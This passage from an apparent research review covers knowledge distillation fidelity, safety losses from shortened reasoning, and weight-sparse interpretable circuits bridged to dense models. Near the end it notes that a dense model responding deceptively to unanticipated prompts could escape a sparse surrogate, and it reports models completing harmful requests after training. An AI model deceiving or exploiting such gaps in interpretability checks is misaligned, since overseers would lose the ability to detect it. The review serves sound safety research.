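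Stanton and colleagues then checked whether students matched their teachers on the distillation data itself. A ResNet-56 student with the same architecture as its teacher agreed with it on only 95% of that data when 50,000 artificial images were added, and on about 60% when rotated, flipped and recoloured images were combined. An exact match was possible, since the student could have had the teacher's weights, but training did not find one.

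A smaller network, ResNet-20, made the failure easier to study. Its student agreed with the teacher on 79% of the distillation data after 300 passes through it and on 83.3% after 5,000. Changing the optimizer from stochastic gradient descent to Adam made the match worse. The researchers then started the student part of the way toward the solution, at

θ = λθ_teacher + (1 − λ)θ_random.

The student still settled at a poor solution for λ up to 0.25, but at λ = 0.375 it reached the teacher's low-loss region and agreed with the teacher almost completely. The obstacle for this network is therefore the path training takes from a random start.

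Giving the student the teacher's *initial* weights did not increase test agreement (77.1%, compared with 77.2% from fresh random weights), although it made the two networks' internal activity slightly more alike. This fits the experiments on low-loss paths, in which networks with the same starting weights usually ended up in different regions.

Optimization is only part of the explanation. With just the standard flips and crops, the ResNet-56 student matched its teacher almost perfectly on the distillation data but not on new images, so in that case the data did not constrain the student enough. The heavily altered images gave the worst match during training but better test agreement than some milder alterations. Developers thus face a trade-off, because the varied data that would better constrain the student also makes the teacher harder to match.

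### Students with less data than their teachers

In those experiments the student usually had at least as much data as the teacher. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues, 2025) also tested students that had only a fraction of the teacher's data. It trained students in pairs, one on the correct labels and one on the teacher's outputs. On CIFAR-100, students with all the teacher's data reached 74.4% accuracy when trained on the labels, and distillation added 2.1 percentage points. With a tenth of the data, they reached 35.4%, and distillation added 25.5 points.

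Across data sets and amounts of data, the students that gained the most accuracy from distillation also gained the most agreement with the teacher. Lanzillotta and colleagues therefore revise the earlier conclusion and say that matching the teacher does seem to account for most of the benefit, though agreement never reached 100%. Part of this link is arithmetic, because a student's accuracy limits how often it can agree with the teacher. If the teacher is 74.4% accurate, a student with 35.4% accuracy can agree with it on at most 61% of images, while a student with 60.9% accuracy can agree on up to 86.5%. When the student has little data of its own, it can hardly become accurate without also agreeing more with the teacher.

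The same paper also reports the opposite case. The researchers built a teacher to classify 196 kinds of car by taking a network trained on a larger image collection and retraining only its last layer on about 8,000 images. The teacher was 55.0% accurate on the validation images, while its student reached 73.8% and a student trained on labels reached 70.2%. The teacher and its student must therefore disagree on at least 18.8% of the images. Distillation worked well as a training method, but the student would be a poor guide to the teacher's mistakes.

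Lanzillotta and colleagues also compared the networks' internal features, using a measure that does not depend on the order of the neurons. In image tasks, distilled students were more similar to the teacher than label-trained students were, especially when data was scarce. Students distilled from different starting weights were also unusually similar to one another. But comparisons of individual neurons were inconclusive, and in language tasks the distilled student's features were often less like the teacher's than were those of a student trained without the teacher. These results give some reason to expect an image student to organize its inputs as the teacher does, but not to assume that a claim about a particular neuron in one network holds for the other.

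### Answers and reasoning in language models

In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) tested distillation on language models, using students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and teachers with up to 14 billion. One of their three methods trains the student on the teacher's written answers. In another, the teacher also gives feedback on answers the student writes. The smallest Qwen student improved by 10.4% on mathematics and the largest by 0.2%.

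They measured agreement with the teacher on final answers, and compared written reasoning by counting shared words and phrases. Agreement on answers had no statistically significant correlation with performance on any of the eight commonsense tasks or on four of the six mathematics tasks, and correlated negatively with performance on the other two. Similarity of reasoning did not correlate significantly with performance on any task. A second measure of that similarity, based on meaning instead of wording, ranked the models almost identically.

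Ramesh and colleagues conclude that distillation can pass on the ability to do a task without passing on the teacher's way of doing it. Their negative correlations need careful reading, though, because what their tables call performance seems to be the gain from distillation rather than the final score. In mathematics it correlates at −0.66 with the student's size, and larger students do not score worse. A negative correlation between agreement and final scores would also be odd. If a teacher answers 95% of questions correctly, a student's agreement with the teacher and its accuracy can differ by at most five percentage points, since they differ only on questions the teacher gets wrong.

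Those are the questions that matter for safety, and measuring overall agreement does little to answer them. A teacher and a student that each fail on 5% of inputs can agree on 90% of inputs even if they never fail on the same one.

### Variation between students

A language model can also answer the same prompt differently each time, but distillation often uses only one sampled response per prompt. Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, distilled GPT-2 into the smaller DistilGPT2 on biomedical questions. The students' responses varied less than the teacher's because each student was trained on only one of the teacher's many possible answers to each question.

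This matters for rare behaviour. If a teacher gives a harmful answer to some prompt once in a hundred times, a single sampled answer has a 99% chance of being harmless. A student could still learn the right frequency from many similar prompts, but not from that prompt alone. If it doesn't learn the right frequency, testing it on that prompt would suggest that the teacher is safer than it is.

The narrowing did not appear in every experiment. When Cui and Pei distilled 20 students from the same starting weights on the same teacher outputs, the students were very similar to one another, and their responses varied slightly more than the teacher's. But small random changes to the weights before distillation made students diverge from each other and from the teacher, so a finding about one student may not hold for another student of the same teacher.

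Using five responses per prompt instead of one roughly doubled the best method's R² between the teacher's variation and the student's, from 0.071 to 0.152. The correlation was still weak, and the variation between students did not fall. All these language models are tiny by current standards, and larger ones may be less sensitive.

### Models trained to reason more briefly

Developers also shorten the step-by-step reasoning that models write before answering, which saves computation without removing parameters. In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after such changes. The clearest loss of safety came from L1, which they class as distillation. However, L1 uses reinforcement learning to control how long the same model reasons, rather than training a smaller student.

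The table shows their results for Qwen3-8B. The first two columns of figures come from 400 harmful requests, and the third from harmful tasks that require tool use.

| Version | Safe responses | Reasoning length (tokens) | Harmful tasks completed | Multilingual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.8% | 682 | 55.5% | 65.9% |
| L1, exact length | 58.8% | 553 | 61.7% | 68.2% |
| L1, maximum length | 58.0% | 505 | 61.3% | 67.2% |
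| TokenSkip | 65.3% | 500 | 54.3% | 60.3% |
| Told to be concise | 63.0% | 880 | 52.0% | 69.0% |

L1 made the model less safe while improving its multilingual accuracy, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the change. Zeng and colleagues suggest that training may overwrite earlier safety training, or that longer reasoning helps the model identify harmful requests. Length alone can't be the cause, because TokenSkip, which removes tokens from the reasoning, shortened it about as much as the second L1 version did but lowered safety by only 3.5 points instead of 10.8. Telling the model to be concise also lowered safety, even though its reasoning on these requests became longer.

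The effect also differed between models. In two smaller models, L1 changed the number of safe responses to the 400 requests by three to seven, which could easily be chance. Both had responded safely to less than a third of the requests beforehand, so they had fewer safe responses to lose. Zeng and colleagues also trained models to prefer answers that were both shorter and better. In one 8-billion-parameter model, this cut the reasoning on harmful requests from 1,378 tokens to 376 and raised safe responses from 71.5% to 82.2%.

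Tests of this last model would give false reassurance about the original. Tests of UNICOMP's Minitron students would mostly give false alarms about their teacher, because the students refused far fewer harmful requests than it did.

### Training with most weights at zero

Distillation trains a student to match the full network's outputs but doesn't constrain how the student computes them. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the internal computation simple from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. When each neuron has only a few connections, the model cannot easily spread a concept over many neurons or use one neuron in many unrelated computations.

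At each training step, the optimizer updates the weights and then all but the largest weights in each matrix are set to zero. At the strictest setting about one weight in 1,000 survives, so a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix keeps about 4,200 of its 4.2 million weights. Training starts with a dense network and gradually lowers the number of nonzero weights allowed, usually over the first half of the run. Every weight still receives a gradient, so a connection removed at one step can return later if its update is large enough. A milder rule keeps only about a quarter of the signals inside the network active at a time.

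The sparse network's final connections emerge during a single training run. Unlike a lottery ticket, the network has no full version from which it was cut.

### Finding circuits in the sparse models

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations of a piece of code. In one task, it has to close a string with either a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask over the model's nodes, which are individual neurons and the channels that carry signals between layers. The training minimized a combination of the task loss and the number of nodes kept. They mean-ablated the nodes outside the mask. They defined the circuit for each task as the smallest one that reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

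Circuits in the sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits in a dense model that performed equally well on ordinary text. Part of this difference may come from the counting method. The mask removes whole nodes, not individual connections, and in a dense model nearly every pair of neighbouring nodes is connected. Ten neurons and ten input channels have 100 connections between them in a dense model, but only 40 if sparse training leaves four per neuron. Some of the dense circuit's connections may also be unnecessary, but removing only nodes would not show this.

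The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe completely, with 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron in the first layer responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

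Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the preceding text, so a higher average means deeper nesting. But the average also falls as the text gets longer. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 among ten tokens but only 0.02 among 100. As Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit, the complete sparse model failed to close long nested lists properly. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment could also make it close a simple list with two brackets.

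The long-list failure also occurred in dense models of similar ability. A separately trained model can thus help researchers identify possible failures to test for directly in other models. But the dense models may not count brackets in the same way, since other mechanisms could also weaken as the text gets longer.

Deleting the circuits badly damaged performance on their tasks, so they were necessary as well as sufficient. They did not pass a stricter test, which replaces the activity of supposedly irrelevant nodes with any activity those nodes might have during ordinary use. The researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and spent about a day on each. In the more complicated circuits, some concepts were still spread across several nodes, and some nodes took part in unrelated tasks.

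### Costs and scale

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and to run as equally capable dense models. Graphics chips are fast because they multiply large, regular blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights prevent this. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues argue that even specialized chips could not close it, because they would need room for the wiring to route each weight separately.

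A larger sparse model with the same number of nonzero weights was both more capable and easier to interpret. But the researchers had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits simple. They hope to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3, a language model from 2020, but do not expect sparse training to produce interpretable versions of the most advanced models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists weight-sparse training among methods that make a model interpretable by design. It is too late to design a model that is already in use this way, so researchers need some way to connect the sparse model to the existing one.

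### Bridges to an existing dense model

Gao and colleagues tried to make this connection with bridges, which are maps that translate between the internal activity of a dense model and a sparse one. They leave the dense model unchanged and train the sparse model and the bridges together, with one bridge before each attention block and each MLP. An encoder translates the dense model's activity into the sparse model's with a linear map, followed by a step that keeps only the largest values. A decoder translates back with only a linear map.

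Besides the ordinary loss on text, training uses three measures of the match:

- the error of each translation, in both directions;
- the difference from the dense model's output when a run starts in the dense model, crosses a bridge and finishes in the sparse one;
- the same difference when a run starts in the sparse model and finishes in the dense one.

Low values mean that either model can take over from the other partway through. The dense model in the experiments had four layers and therefore eight blocks, so there are 256 ways to choose a dense or sparse version of each block. Training covers only runs that switch models once, so it does not directly ensure that other mixtures work.

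The researchers then used the sparse model to predict how to change the dense one. They picked a channel in a sparse circuit that seemed to represent a concept, such as the type of quotation mark, and measured the difference Δ in its activity between a single-quoted and a double-quoted string. If g is the direction in the dense model to which the decoder maps this channel, the intervention is

h → h + sΔg,

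where h is the dense model's activity and s is a strength between 0 and 1. On a double-quoted string, this sharply raised the dense model's probability of closing with a single mark. In a second test, they changed a channel that signals whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model became more likely to write a colon after "return True", where it doesn't belong, but the effect was smaller.

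Both tests changed the dense model itself, so they show directly that its activity at those points in the network contains a direction that influences the choice of quotation mark or colon in the way the sparse model predicted.

The tests do not show that the dense model computes these answers with the circuit found in the sparse one. Bridges match the activity between blocks, but two blocks can turn the same input into the same output differently, just as one program might square a number by multiplying and another by looking it up in a table. The model may also use directions other than the one that changes the answer, since GPT-2 has backup components. The direction alone is weak evidence for the sparse circuit because researchers might find a similar one without a sparse model by subtracting the dense model's activity on double-quoted strings from its activity on single-quoted ones.

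Stronger evidence would come from testing predictions about the dense model that depend on the circuit's details. For example, if the sparse circuit relies on one attention head to carry the type of quotation mark, blocking the corresponding signal in the dense model should remove the ability, and blocking equally large signals elsewhere should not. The published tests cover two tasks in one four-layer model, and the researchers chose the channels by hand.

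Gao and colleagues suggest saving computation by training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow but important set of inputs, such as those involving refusal or deception. The sparse model would then match the dense one, at best, only on inputs like those in the set. If the dense model responded deceptively to a kind of prompt that nobody thought to include, it could be using parts that the sparse model never learned to imitate.
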